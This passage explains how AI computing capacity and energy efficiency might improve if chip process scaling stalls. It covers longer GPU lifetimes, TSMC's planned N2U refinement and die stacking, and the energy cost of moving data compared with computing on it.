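Owners would also have less reason to replace their chips. Ho and colleagues put a GPU's useful life at about five years, partly because newer hardware makes it obsolete. Suppose a developer spends the same amount each year and keeps its chips for eight years instead of five. The older chips would add 15% to its total computing capacity if new chips improve 1.4× a year, 22% if new chips improve 1.27× a year, and 60% if new chips don't improve at all. This gain would happen only once, and the older chips would still need power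 and space.

Chipmakers can still make small improvements to an established process. TSMC plans to introduce N2U, a refinement of its 2 nm process, in 2028. It uses 8 to 10% less power than N2P or runs 3 to 4% faster, and its density is only 2 to 3% higher. Such refinements could save some energy during a plateau, but much less than the 25 to 30% that A14 saves over N2.

Designers would have several chip generations to learn one manufacturing process, and AI tools could search more designs for it. There is limited room to make arithmetic more efficient, because matrix instructions have little overhead left to remove.

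Moving data offers more room to save energy. Ho and colleagues list about 150 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) for one 16-bit operation and about 5,000 for reading a single bit from external memory. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes more energy than 500 operations, so chips reuse each number many times.

Chipmakers can shorten the distance data travels without smaller transistors. TSMC plans to stack A14 dies on top of each other in 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit of area as its N2 stacks. It also expects optical links inside the package to use half as much power as plug-in modules on the circuit board. On imec's roadmap, fast memory moves into the interposer beneath the processor at the A5 node, and the memory's density there rises from about 40 megabits per square millimetre at N2 to 300 at A2. Always Be Curious estimates that memory in the interposer uses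 about a tenth as much energy per bit as a separate memory stack. This saving applies only to data that fits in the interposer, so a large model's weights would still have to come from the memory stacks.
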